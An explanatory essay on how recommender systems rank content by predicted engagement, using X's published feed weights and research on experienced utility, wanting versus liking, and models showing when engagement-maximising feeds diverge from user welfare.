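# Engagement Metrics as Reward Signals and Their Divergence from User Wellbeing

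## How recommender systems are rewarded for engagement

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or songs, for each user. Social media feeds, video sites, streaming services and online shops all use them. Because a large platform holds far more material than anyone could look through, the software estimates what each person will do with each item and ranks items mostly by how likely they are to draw engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop with people from seven major platforms, defines engagement as an action that a user takes on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment, a repost, or time spent watching. It distinguishes engagement from retention, which is whether and how often the user chooses to come back.

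Researchers and platform staff disagree about how well these engagement counts track what is good for the user. The disagreement is hard to follow without some knowledge of how recommender systems work, because they use engagement at several points and for a different purpose at each.

### From candidates to a ranked list

X, formerly Twitter, currently offers the best public view of a working feed. In August 2026 it published the code and numerical settings for its "For You" feed. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules.

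When someone opens the app, the system first selects candidates, a step engineers also call retrieval, which cuts millions of posts down to a few thousand. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the release, describes the components. One of them, Thunder, fetches recent posts from accounts the person follows, while Phoenix and SimClusters search posts from everyone else. Phoenix represents the viewer and every post as lists of numbers, and it is trained to place a viewer's list close to those of posts the viewer would probably engage with. It then returns the nearest posts. This method is crude but fast enough to search a huge collection.

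A larger model then estimates how likely the viewer is to like each candidate post, reply to it, copy its link, report it, follow or block its author, and so on. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose author read the code with the help of an AI tool, counts about sixty such predictions, including the number of seconds the viewer will spend looking. The model learns to make these predictions from logs. Each time the platform showed someone a post becomes a training example, labeled 1 if the person liked it and 0 if not, and training adjusts the model until its probabilities fit the record. Correctly predicting a like counts for no more than correctly predicting a non-like, so nothing at this stage pushes the number of likes up yet.

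The push comes from the next step, which turns the predictions into one score and sorts the posts by it. Cunningham and colleagues describe the core of the usual score as a linear combination, meaning a weighted sum:

score(u, i) = Σₖ wₖ · P(behaviour k | user u, item i)

Here P is the predicted probability that user u will do behaviour k when shown item i, and wₖ is the weight the company gives to that behaviour. Suppose, for example, a platform counts only likes, with a weight of 1, and replies, with a weight of 10.

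| Invented example | P(like) | P(reply) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.03 = 0.34 |

Post B ranks first, although the viewer is less than half as likely to like it as to like post A. If the company had set the reply weight at 3, the posts would have tied, and at any lower weight post A would have ranked first. The same viewer can therefore see the same two posts in a different order because of a setting the viewer doesn't control.

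The ratio in the example is close to a real one. X's published weights are 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 1 for a repost, 4 for following the author and 20 for copying the link. Some weights are negative, such as −43.2 for pressing "not interested" and −234 for reporting the post. Each weight multiplies the probability that one viewer will take the action, not the number of other people who have taken it. Soon after the release, people misread the weights and claimed that one report cancels 468 likes, so X added a comment to the code to correct this. Antipov explains that a report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like, so it needs a large weight to affect the score. If a viewer has a 0.10 chance of liking a post and a 0.0001 chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.023.

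The system then adjusts the summed scores. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third about 44%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75%. Another step spreads out similar posts. The system selects 50 posts and, after checking which ones the viewer is allowed to see, shows 35 of them. So even a platform that ranks mainly by predicted engagement does not produce a pure engagement ranking, and Cunningham and colleagues note that a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds of extra terms.

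### From one item to a sequence

The weighted sum scores each post on its own, leaving out the post's effect on the rest of the session and on the chance that the viewer opens the app tomorrow. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program takes a series of actions, receives a number (the reward) after each, and learns a rule for choosing actions, called a policy, that makes the total reward large. In a feed, the action is the choice of the next item, and the reward might be minutes watched or a return visit. The total to maximise is usually written r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

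In another invented case, video C would hold a viewer for 10 minutes today and leave a 50% chance of a visit tomorrow. Video D would hold the same viewer for 8 minutes and leave an 80% chance. If a visit counts as 20 minutes of watching and the discount factor γ is 0.9, video C scores 10 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 20 = 19 and video D scores 8 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 20 = 22.4. A system that maximizes only today's minutes picks C, while one that also counts tomorrow's visit picks D.

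A longer horizon can help or harm the user. It lowers the value of material that people watch and then regret, if the regret keeps them away. But it also lets the system increase its reward by changing the user's future behaviour. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026), a tutorial on the mathematics of these systems, models the user's state as xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, yₜ), where yₜ is what the system recommended at time t, so what a person is like tomorrow depends partly on what the feed contained today. A policy rewarded for return visits can therefore gain more reward by strengthening a habit, whether or not the user wants to keep it.

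It is unclear how much platforms use reinforcement learning to raise long-term retention. De Pasquale and colleagues call these methods promising but largely experimental, and not yet widely deployed in production. A less ambitious approach is to keep scoring items one at a time and look for weights that achieve the same goal. This is also hard, because experiments have to be so large and long that a company can try only a few of the possible combinations, and estimates from ordinary usage data confuse the effect of the posts with differences between the people who saw them. Participants in a workshop held by Cunningham and colleagues agreed on a rule of thumb that behaviours requiring more effort or intent, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, tend to be worth more for retention than a quick tap. A high weight on replies may therefore reflect a guess about who will come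 back, without any view on whether replying did the person good.

### The training label, the weights and the launch metric

The claim that a platform "maximises engagement" could refer to the training label (the recorded behaviour that the model learns to predict), the weights in the score, or the launch metric (the number the company uses to decide whether to keep a change). A company can change any one of these without changing the other two.

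The training label determines which behaviours the system can take into account. When Twitter first published parts of its code in 2023, Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* observed that the formula did not seem to use predictions of passive behaviour, such as pausing over a post. It considered this a strength because people pause over trashy material that they would never choose to repost. The August 2026 code does include predicted viewing time, with a weight of 0.004 per second, so 125 seconds add as much to a post's score as a like predicted with certainty. In October 2026 Elon Musk, the owner of X, announced a model to predict viewing time more accurately and another to find posts that people read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* noted that X did not disclose how much influence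 either model would have.

Labels can also be wrong. In November 2026 Musk said that X had been counting video watch time twice on iPhones. Clubic's *Elon Musk annonce un correctif sur X pour limiter les vidéos indésirables* reported that this may have filled feeds with videos people did not want. The error made watch time inaccurate even as a measure of what people did, regardless of whether it reflected their wellbeing. A subtler fault affects every platform. People can click only on what the system shows them, and they click more on items at the top, so the logs partly record the system's earlier choices.

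In July 2026 X began to favour posts between people who follow each other. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*, its head of product said that the feed had lacked information about these mutual follows and that replies had come to feel like a battleground among strangers. The published code raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts from such accounts. X may well have wanted a friendlier feed, but the change still works through the predicted chance of a reply, so a friend's post that the viewer would enjoy reading but not answer gains very little.

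The launch metric is used in a separate process, the A/B test. The company randomly assigns users to two groups, shows one the existing feed and the other a changed version, and compares averages. Because assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change. Cunningham and colleagues report that these tests typically run for one to two weeks, and that companies decide launches using measures such as the difference in clicks, impressions (how many items people saw) or some quality measure. Many companies also keep a "holdback" group without the new features for 6 to 12 months to measure the total effect of a batch of changes. The company's topline goals, such as daily active users or revenue, rank above these metrics.

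The result of a test can depend on how long it runs. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-like, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. By three months, it had risen above that of the comparison group. A team that judged the change by watch time at three weeks would have rejected it, even though it eventually increased watch time.

A/B testing also works as a slow optimiser. Suppose a company removes the ranking weight on comments because it thinks that weight rewards quarrels, but still judges every launch by time spent. Over the following year, engineers propose dozens of other changes, to the candidate search, the diversity rules or the layout, and the company keeps only those that raise time spent. If quarrels hold people's attention, some of these changes will probably bring them back without anyone intending it. If the company instead changes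 only the launch metric, the old weights stay in place until somebody tests new ones.

### Reward signal, utility function and welfare

The reward signal is a number inside a company's software, such as minutes watched. A utility function is a numerical ranking of options that an observer ascribes to a person, under which the person's choices look like attempts to maximize something. Welfare, or wellbeing, is how well the person's life goes.

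Consider a man who watches short videos until two in the morning. The reward signal records 180 minutes. An economist who infers wants from choices may write down a utility function in which, that evening, videos stand above sleep. Neither the minutes nor the function tells us whether the evening was good for him. He may have been ill and glad of the company, or he may have meant to stop at eleven. (Utility itself comes in several kinds, depending on whether one reads it from choices, feelings or considered judgement.)

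The technical literature can blur the difference between engagement and benefit to the user. De Pasquale and colleagues say that a recommender learns to predict the "expected utility" of showing an item to a user. They then explain that most platforms log behaviour and do not collect ratings, so the task usually amounts to predicting clicks or estimating utility from those logs. The word "utility" is harmless as the name of a score, but it misleads readers who take it for a finding about benefit. Stray and Hadfield (2023) point out in *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* that clickbait exists, so a click does not show that the item was good.

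Better prediction can correct for accidental taps and videos that played with nobody watching, which brings the reward signal closer to what people choose, but it cannot make people choose what is good for them. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that the errors are skewed towards quick emotional reactions. These are more frequent than considered reactions and more alike from person to person, so they are easier to predict, and a system trained to predict behaviour will come to specialise in them. The mechanism is plausible, but Lerman offers it as a framework and a research agenda, without new measurements of the size of the effect, and acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether social media harms mental health.

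### Why companies chose behaviour over ratings

Early recommender research focused on ratings rather than clicks. In the Netflix Prize, a contest that opened in 2006, entrants mainly had to predict how users would rate films. A rating records a user's opinion, but the user has to stop to give it, and most people usually don't, whereas everyone who scrolls produces behavioural data. Platforms can survey only a small fraction of their users, although several now train models to predict survey answers.

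Companies can also measure behaviour such as clicks within seconds, which suits a two-week test. Cunningham and colleagues found that changes in ranking seldom affect measures of satisfaction or wellbeing enough for a typical experiment to detect, so a company that launched only changes that measurably improved wellbeing would launch very few.

Behaviour is also closely tied to revenue, because platforms can show more advertisements to people who stay longer and return more often. Several platforms told the workshop that they had kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years, and that these users spent substantially less time there and came back less. In Twitter's test, which began in 2016, users on the chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day. The ordinary feeds also use quality terms and other ingredients, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of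 ranking by predicted engagement. Still, such results gave companies a strong commercial reason to rank by behaviour, and some reason to think that users preferred it. Firms have argued more about which behaviour to count than about whether to count it. YouTube, for example, moved from clicks towards watch time in 2012.

Plentiful data isn't necessarily representative. A small share of users often accounts for most of the engagement, and anyone who wants reach can manufacture more of it. The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and is usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. A click may be a fair sign of interest when nothing depends on it, but it becomes a much poorer one when publishers write headlines to win clicks and ranking software gives the most space to those who succeed.

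## Decision utility, experienced utility and reflective judgement

We can't judge whether an engagement metric is a good proxy without saying what it should stand for. Economists call this "utility", but the word has two meanings. The 18th-century English philosopher Jeremy Bentham used it to mean pleasure and the absence of pain. Most modern economists use it to mean the weight an option carries in a person's decisions, which they infer from the person's choices. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) call the first experienced utility and the second decision utility. They argue that researchers can measure both and that the two can differ.

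Their example is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is equally willing to use either toaster. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utility. Anyone who saw only a log of his choices would conclude that he didn't mind which one he used.

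### Adding up the moments

Kahneman and his co-authors divide experienced utility further, because an outcome such as an evening online takes time and people can judge it before, during or after.

| Kind of utility | What it refers to | How to find it for a session on a feed |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The weight of an option in a choice | Observe whether the person opens the app and keeps watching |
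| Predicted | How good or bad the person expects it to feel | Ask beforehand |
| Moment ("instant" in the paper) | Pleasure or displeasure right now | Ask repeatedly during the session |
| Total | Moment utility added up over the episode | Calculate it from the moment ratings |
| Remembered | How good or bad it seems in retrospect | Ask afterwards |

Total utility is a standard for judging episodes, and people don't necessarily carry out the sum in their heads. Kahneman and colleagues derive it from three conditions. Adding a stretch of neutral time, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, leaves the total unchanged. Raising the pleasure of any moment never lowers the total. Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole. Given a technical assumption about continuity, anyone who accepts these conditions must rank episodes by

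U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is moment utility at time t, and v is a function that equals 0 at the neutral point and never falls as u rises. If the rating scale has even steps, so that going from 1 to 2 means as much as going from 4 to 5, v drops out and the total is the plain sum of moment utility over time. The order of the moments then makes no difference.

The conditions are demanding because the ratings must reflect every effect of earlier events on the present moment. A strenuous walk feels different after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a desk, and the rating during the walk has to capture that difference.

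Predictions are a weak substitute for such ratings. In two experiments that Kahneman and colleagues review, people had the same ice cream, yogurt or music repeatedly for a week and could not predict how their liking for it would change. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) describe two systematic errors. People underestimate how far they will get used to a change, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are attending to. A notification could plausibly cause the second error by drawing someone's attention to one message.

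### What people remember of an episode

People usually judge a past episode from memory, and its most intense and final moments count heavily in that judgement. The average of the ratings at those two moments predicts the overall judgement well, which psychologists call the peak-end rule. The length of the episode has little separate influence, which they call duration neglect.

Barbara Fredrickson and Kahneman showed people sixteen short, plotless clips, half of them pleasant (such as a coral reef) and half unpleasant (such as an amputation). Each clip had a version of about 45 seconds and one of about two minutes. Viewers moved a knob to show how they felt as they watched, then rated each clip as a whole. The peak-end average correlated with the overall rating at 0.77 for pleasant clips and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. After the researchers controlled for that average, clip length had almost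 no correlation with the overall rating. Of these experiments, this one most resembles a video feed, although its viewers watched passively and the researchers chose the clips.

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) tested whether such memories could lead people to choose more pain. In the short trial, 32 male students held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the water slowly warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Half of the students did the short trial first. The researchers then asked the students which trial they would rather repeat.

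Of the 32 participants, 22 chose the long trial, even though it contained all the pain of the short one plus another half minute of it. Among the 21 who had felt a clear drop in discomfort at the end, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the 11 who had felt little or no drop. When the researchers repeated the experiment with new participants and no moment-by-moment ratings, 24 of 37 chose it. On average, participants in the main experiment judged correctly which trial had lasted longer, but they didn't use that knowledge when choosing. Kahneman and colleagues also mention related unpublished experiments in which people who compared hypothetical long and short trials directly almost always chose the short one.

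Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested the idea on 682 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. For a random half of the patients, the doctor let the tip of the tube rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This extra time hurt less than the earlier stages. Pain in the final minutes averaged 1.7 on a ten-point scale for these patients and 2.5 for the others. Afterwards, the patients with the longer procedure rated their total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10, and the others rated theirs at 4.9.

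The effect on behaviour was less clear. Over a typical follow-up of about five years, 53% of the patients with the longer ending returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others. This difference could easily have been due to chance, and it became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the procedure and abnormal findings.

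The peak-end rule is also only a rough guide. Patients' average pain over the whole procedure correlated more strongly with remembered discomfort (0.56) than did either the worst moment (0.44) or the final minutes (0.33) alone. Length correlated at only 0.10. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) pooled the results of many studies and found a large peak-end effect, stronger than the effect of duration. Other experiments suggest that people do take duration into account when they know an experience well, such as a regular commute. Someone who scrolls every evening may therefore give more weight to a session's length than a student does when judging a first plunge into cold water.

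### Three sessions and three rankings

Suppose a viewer rates every minute on a scale from −10 to +10, with 0 as neutral. Session A lasts 20 minutes at +3. Session B is session A followed by 40 more minutes of listless scrolling at −0.5. Session C is 5 minutes at +5.

| Invented session | Watch time | Total experience | Peak-end average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 minutes | 20 × 3 = 60 | (3 + 3) / 2 = 3 |
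| B | 60 minutes | 60 − 40 × 0.5 = 40 | (3 − 0.5) / 2 = 1.25 |
| C | 5 minutes | 5 × 5 = 25 | (5 + 5) / 2 = 5 |

B comes first by watch time, A by total experience and C by the peak-end average. If these ratings are right, and feelings are what matters, a recommender has no reason to prefer B to A. The extra 40 minutes make the hour worse to live through and probably worse to remember. (The "probably" is needed because none of the episodes in the experiments that Kahneman and colleagues review mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments, so B's peak-end score is an extrapolation.)

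The choice between A and C is harder. The totals leave out the value of the rest of the hour, which is 40 minutes after session A and 55 after session C. If that time is worth r points a minute, the hour comes to 60 + 40r with A and 25 + 55r with C. C is better than A when r is above about 2.3, so a short session is best for someone with something good to do next. The platform usually has no record of what the viewer would do next.

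The case against B depends on where neutral lies. If the viewer has rated every minute one point too low, the true ratings are +4, +0.5 and +6, and the totals become 80 for A, 100 for B and 30 for C. The long tail of scrolling was then mildly pleasant, and the session with the most watch time was also the best. Kahneman and colleagues think that people can recognise the neutral point reliably, much as they can tell when water feels neither hot nor cold. Still, it seems easy to misjudge an hour of half-attentive scrolling by one point, and over a long session a small error in the rating becomes a large error in the total.

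Return visits may follow the peak-end average more closely than the total, since people tend to repeat what they remember well. A company that rewarded its recommender for retention could therefore gain by ending a dull session with a delightful clip. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, asks whether doctors should add an interval of milder pain so that patients remember the experience more favourably, and argues that the experiments pose no serious ethical dilemma. A doctor could point to the value of bringing patients back for screening, but it is less clear what a viewer gains from remembering a poor hour fondly.

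### Wanting and liking

Faulty memory is one reason choices can diverge from pleasure. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has studied another. He distinguishes "wanting", the pull that draws an animal towards a reward, from "liking", the pleasure of receiving it. He measures liking in rats by their reactions to taste. Like human babies, they lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones.

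When Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine (a chemical messenger) in parts of rats' brains, the animals stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. But they still reacted to sugar with the usual signs of pleasure. Mutant mice with unusually high dopamine went after sugar more eagerly but showed no more pleasure when they tasted it. With Terry Robinson, Berridge proposed that addictive drugs can make the wanting system oversensitive to drugs and the cues that go with them, so that a person may crave a drug more and more without enjoying it more.

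This work gives good reason to think that the drive to pursue a reward can be out of proportion to the pleasure it brings, so opening an app forty times a day does not prove that the user enjoys it. But we cannot infer from the experiments how many users this applies to. The researchers changed dopamine with toxins and genetic alterations, and drugs such as cocaine act on it chemically, whereas a feed works through sight, sound and learning. A notification may well become a cue that triggers wanting, as the smell of a bakery does, without the lasting changes that Berridge and Robinson attribute to drugs. To show something closer to addiction, researchers would have to measure the urge to open the app and the pleasure of using it separately in the same people, and find that the urge grew while the pleasure did not.

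### The case for trusting choices

Even if people sometimes choose badly, someone else might choose worse for them. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, offers three reasons for deferring to people's choices. Those choices may be good proxies for wellbeing, a general policy of deference may lead to better government, and choosing for oneself may matter in its own right.

Users know their own purposes. A mother might spend an hour in a support group for parents of sick children, reading posts that make her sad. The hour would count as a loss if measured by her mood ratings, but she went for advice and company, and to help other parents. Her mood is only part of what she cares about. Kahneman and colleagues allow for this, since they offer total utility only for cases where a separate value judgement makes pleasure and pain a relevant criterion. Defenders of choice can also cite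 how much money people ask for to leave a platform.

Observers also misread choices. Suppose a man decides at noon to stop watching videos at eleven that night, and at eleven carries on. It is tempting to say that he gave in to the moment. In the usual model of such behaviour, a person values a course of action at

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

where u₀ is enjoyment now, u₁ and u₂ are enjoyment in later periods, δ is ordinary discounting, and β is a number below 1 that shrinks everything except the present. On one interpretation, the person's real interests involve only δ, and β is a bias towards the present. Bernheim points out that another interpretation fits exactly the same choices. The person's real interests may fall off faster, by βδ per period, while irrational anxiety about the distant future inflates its importance. The man then made his mistake at noon, when he worried too much about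 the next morning. No record of his choices can tell an observer which interpretation is right.

A further problem arises when the observer controls the feed, because a platform allowed to overrule its users for their own good can use that permission to serve its own interests. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that people generally know what is good for them, but they accept the value of freedom and the risk of abused power as sound reasons not to interfere.

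These are strong arguments against dictating what people may watch, but they are weaker as a defence of ranking by engagement. When a user watches the next video, they have chosen it from a list the platform composed, and the alternative was to leave at that moment. That doesn't show they would choose this feed over one with a different ranking. Nor can the platform stay neutral, since it has to put the posts in some order.

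### Choices made in error

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, keep choice as the standard without endorsing every choice. Roughly, a person unambiguously chooses x over y if they never pick y when x is available. Bernheim and Rangel write a choice situation as (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is a circumstance that may sway the choice but has no bearing on how good the options are, such as the time of the decision or how a screen presents the options. The man above chose sleep at noon and videos at eleven, so he made opposite choices from the same X under a different d. Bernheim and Rangel draw no conclusion about which is better for him, and they accept that some cases will stay unresolved.

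They reduce the number of such cases by discarding choices that people made while misunderstanding their options. Someone may have overlooked an option, forgotten a relevant fact, forecast the consequences wrongly or learned too slowly from experience. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who step in front of cars because they look only to the left. These visitors don't know a car is coming, so what they do when they have noticed the traffic is better evidence of what they want. On this definition, a mistake is a choice that someone makes under a misunderstanding and that conflicts with the choices they make without it.

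Clickbait fits the definition well, since the reader clicks because the headline promises something the article does not contain. A viewer who believes ten minutes have passed when it has been fifty also fits the definition. One can check either case by giving the person the missing fact and seeing whether the choice changes.

Regret alone does not show which of a person's choices reflects what they really want. Some people trust a choice made calmly in advance because temptation is absent, while others think a pleasure can be properly appreciated only when it is close. Bernheim and Rangel argue that asking the person in advance which choice should count doesn't resolve this, because the answer is itself a choice made at a distance. In contrast, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a person's actual preferences as those of their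 patient, long-run self. Many users would probably agree with that assumption, but it is a value judgement that data on choices cannot establish.

Bernheim and Rangel see no good reason to automatically favor the kind of choice a person makes more often, since people may decide best in a situation that seldom arises. A platform may hold ten thousand records of a user watching the next video and one of the same user setting a daily time limit, but those counts don't settle which choice better reflects the user's wellbeing.

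The approach therefore relies on outside evidence about which choices are based on a misunderstanding. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argued that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward when drug-related cues are present, and that choices made under those conditions should not guide welfare judgements. Applying this argument to feeds would require evidence of a similar malfunction in people who scroll, and Berridge's animal experiments do not provide it.

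### Reflective judgement

People can also reflect carefully afterwards on whether something was worth their time. This reflective judgement is a third standard, alongside choice and feeling. People may conclude that they chose badly, and they can consider their aims, duties and missed alternatives as well as pleasure. Reflective judgement differs from remembered utility, which concerns only how good or bad the experience seems in retrospect.

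Suppose a man watches a 50-minute documentary about the war that drove his parents from their country. His experience rates −1 per minute, for a total of −50, but he later calls it one of the best things he has seen all year. The next evening he watches celebrities quarrel for 40 minutes at +2 per minute, for a total of +80, and wishes he had done almost anything else. The quarrels score 130 points higher on total experience, but he judges the documentary better. He also watched the documentary for ten minutes longer, so a ranking by engagement can match a person's reflective judgement even when a ranking by pleasure does not.

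Some conflicts of this kind disappear when experience is summed over a longer period. Three hours of late-night videos at +2 per minute come to +360, but if the viewer then spends 12 tired hours at −0.6, the total falls by 432 to −72, which agrees with his regret. Kahneman and colleagues allow for such sums, because an outcome in their theory can include several separate episodes. Regret about the celebrity quarrels may be different. If the man slept well and missed nothing he would have enjoyed more, extending the period will not reproduce his judgement that the quarrels were a trivial way to spend an evening.

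Reflective judgements can also be wrong, partly because they rely on memory. In the cold-water experiment, participants said on average that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, even though it contained nearly identical pain for the first minute and then more. People may also give the answer that sounds respectable, or condemn the next morning an evening of rest that they needed. A judgement deserves more weight if the person makes it with the facts at hand, such as how long the session lasted and what was in it, and repeats it on another day. If the man still prefers the documentary then, measuring his mood better won't resolve the conflict. Whoever designs his feed has to decide whether his evenings should feel pleasant or seem worthwhile to him.

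## Mathematical models of when engagement and welfare part

Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of a platform that wants to make its users happy but knows little about them beyond how long they stay. They left out advertising and profit to see whether good intentions and session data are enough to do that. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have hoped the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been a much safer guess.

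### Two selves and four numbers

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user goes through a feed one item at a time, and two selves share the decisions. An impulsive self (system 1) reacts to the item on the screen. A reflective self (system 2) looks ahead and compares the feed with whatever else the user could be doing. Only the reflective self's gains count as welfare. Four quantities describe the user and the feed.

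| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v | Average value of an item to the reflective self, while it still wants more |
| W | Value of spending the same time elsewhere |
| q | Chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more (the "span" of the content) |
| p | Chance that the impulsive self takes the next item automatically (the "moreishness" of the content) |

After each item, there is a chance p that the user continues without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides, staying only if it still wants more. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. It can't predict any particular session, but it knows how sessions turn out on average and opens the app only if it expects to gain.

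A session then has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective self wants to stop. In this phase the user always sees one item, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, so the expected number of items is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q). Each item gives the user an average value of v and takes time worth W, so the phase has an expected net value of (v − W)/(1 − q).

In the second phase, the reflective self would like to leave but gets to decide only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. One extra item follows with probability p, another with probability p², and so on, which makes p + p² + … = p/(1 − p) extra items on average. They bring the reflective self nothing, and each still costs W. Adding the two phases gives

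E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

where E[S] is expected welfare and E[T] is the expected number of items in a session. If the formula for welfare comes out negative, the user stays away and both are zero.

Rearranging the two formulas gives E[S] = v/(1 − q) − W·E[T]. Welfare is everything the user gets out of the session minus the value of the time it took. A longer session makes the user better off only if it adds more value than the extra time is worth.

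### Longer sessions with opposite effects

With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, a feed that never hooks the impulsive self (p = 0) initially produces an average session of 5 items, which is worth 5 to the user. The platform then tests changes to the feed and keeps those that lengthen sessions.

Some of these changes may make the feed more moreish without improving it, so that p rises while v and q stay the same. Others may improve it. In the improved feed below, p stays at 0 while v and q rise by the same amount, v to 2.1 and q to 0.9.

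| Average session | Welfare if only p rises | Welfare if v and q rise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 items | 5 (p = 0) | 5 |
| 6 items | 4 (p = 0.5) | 6.2 |
| 9 items | 1 (p = 0.8) | 9.8 |
| 10 items | 0 (p = 5/6) | 11 |

A platform that records only session length can observe the left-hand column but can't tell which of the other two columns applies. A bigger or more careful A/B test wouldn't help, because random assignment shows that the change to the feed lengthened sessions, and both kinds of change have that effect.

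As p rises in the moreish feed, engagement climbs steadily from 5 items to a maximum of 10 at p = 5/6. At that point the feed is worth nothing to the user, who is indifferent between visiting and staying away. If p rises any further, the user quits and engagement drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues think this is a plausible explanation for why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

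Moreishness isn't always bad in the model, because people may also value the content that grabs them. Suppose that v rises with p, so that v = 2 + 0.8p, while q stays at 0.8. Welfare is then 5 + 4p − p/(1 − p). It rises from 5 at p = 0 to a peak of 6 at p = 0.5, where the average session is 6 items, and then falls. At p = 0.8, sessions average 9 items and welfare is 4.2. Sessions are longest at about p = 0.90, where they average 13.6 items and welfare is zero. A platform that raises p to lengthen sessions also raises welfare until sessions average 6 items, but it can't tell from its data that it should stop there.

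Kleinberg and colleagues prove that these examples cover most of what can go wrong. If the feed that maximizes engagement is strictly worse for the user than the feed that maximizes welfare, then it must be more moreish, or have a longer span and a lower value per item, or both.

Span and value can conflict even when the user has no impulsive self. Suppose a user wants to learn to fix a tap. A concise set of videos has v = 3 and q = 0.5, so with W = 1 the user watches 2 on average and gains 4. A padded series has v = 1.2 and q = 0.9, so the user watches 10 on average and gains only 2. The user is rational to keep watching the padded series, because each video is still slightly better than doing something else. The problem is that the platform offered the worse series because people watched more of it.

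Maximizing engagement can also be nearly harmless. A second theorem limits the user's loss when no available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value per item. For instance, if p never exceeds 0.05, v always stays within 0.05 of 2, and the best feed holds the user for 5 items, then the most engaging feed is at most about 0.6 worse than the best one, which is worth about 5. A site that carried only lectures of similar quality might come close to meeting these conditions, but a site that carries every kind of content is less likely to.

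### What other data could reveal

If session length can't separate the cases, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people after a session how satisfied they are and checking whether longer sessions get better ratings. In the worked example, though, the answers are easy to misread.

With v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0.5, a one-item session is worth 1 on average and a ten-item session about 6.9. Longer sessions are better because they usually happen when the reflective self wanted more. But lowering p to 0 would still raise welfare from 4 to 5. At p = 0.8, the good and bad reasons for long sessions balance, and sessions of every length are worth 1 on average. The survey would find no relationship between length and satisfaction, even though the feed has lost four-fifths of its possible value. Longer sessions look worse only when p exceeds q. A negative correlation in such a survey is therefore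 a strong warning sign, but a positive one doesn't show that making sessions longer would help.

Comparing satisfaction before and after a change that lengthened sessions, which Kleinberg and colleagues also propose, is more informative. The platform could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay. At p = 0.8, a user who wants 5 items sees 9, and the platform could calculate p from the 4 unwanted items. But unwanted time is a poor target, because it is zero even for people who never open the app. In the example where value rises with p, unwanted time is lowest at p = 0, while welfare is highest at p = 0.5, where the user sees one unwanted item per session.

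Counting users as well as minutes helps to show whether moreishness or better content has lengthened sessions. People differ in W because some have better things to do than others. With v = 2 and q = 0.8, a person uses the feed only if W is at most 10 divided by the average session length. When moreishness stretches sessions from 5 items to 9, this cutoff falls from 2 to about 1.1, and the people with the best alternatives leave first. Those who remain have longer sessions, which looks like success if the company measures only minutes per active user. If better content had lengthened sessions by the same amount, nobody would have had a reason to leave. However, people may take longer than a two-week test to give up on an app.

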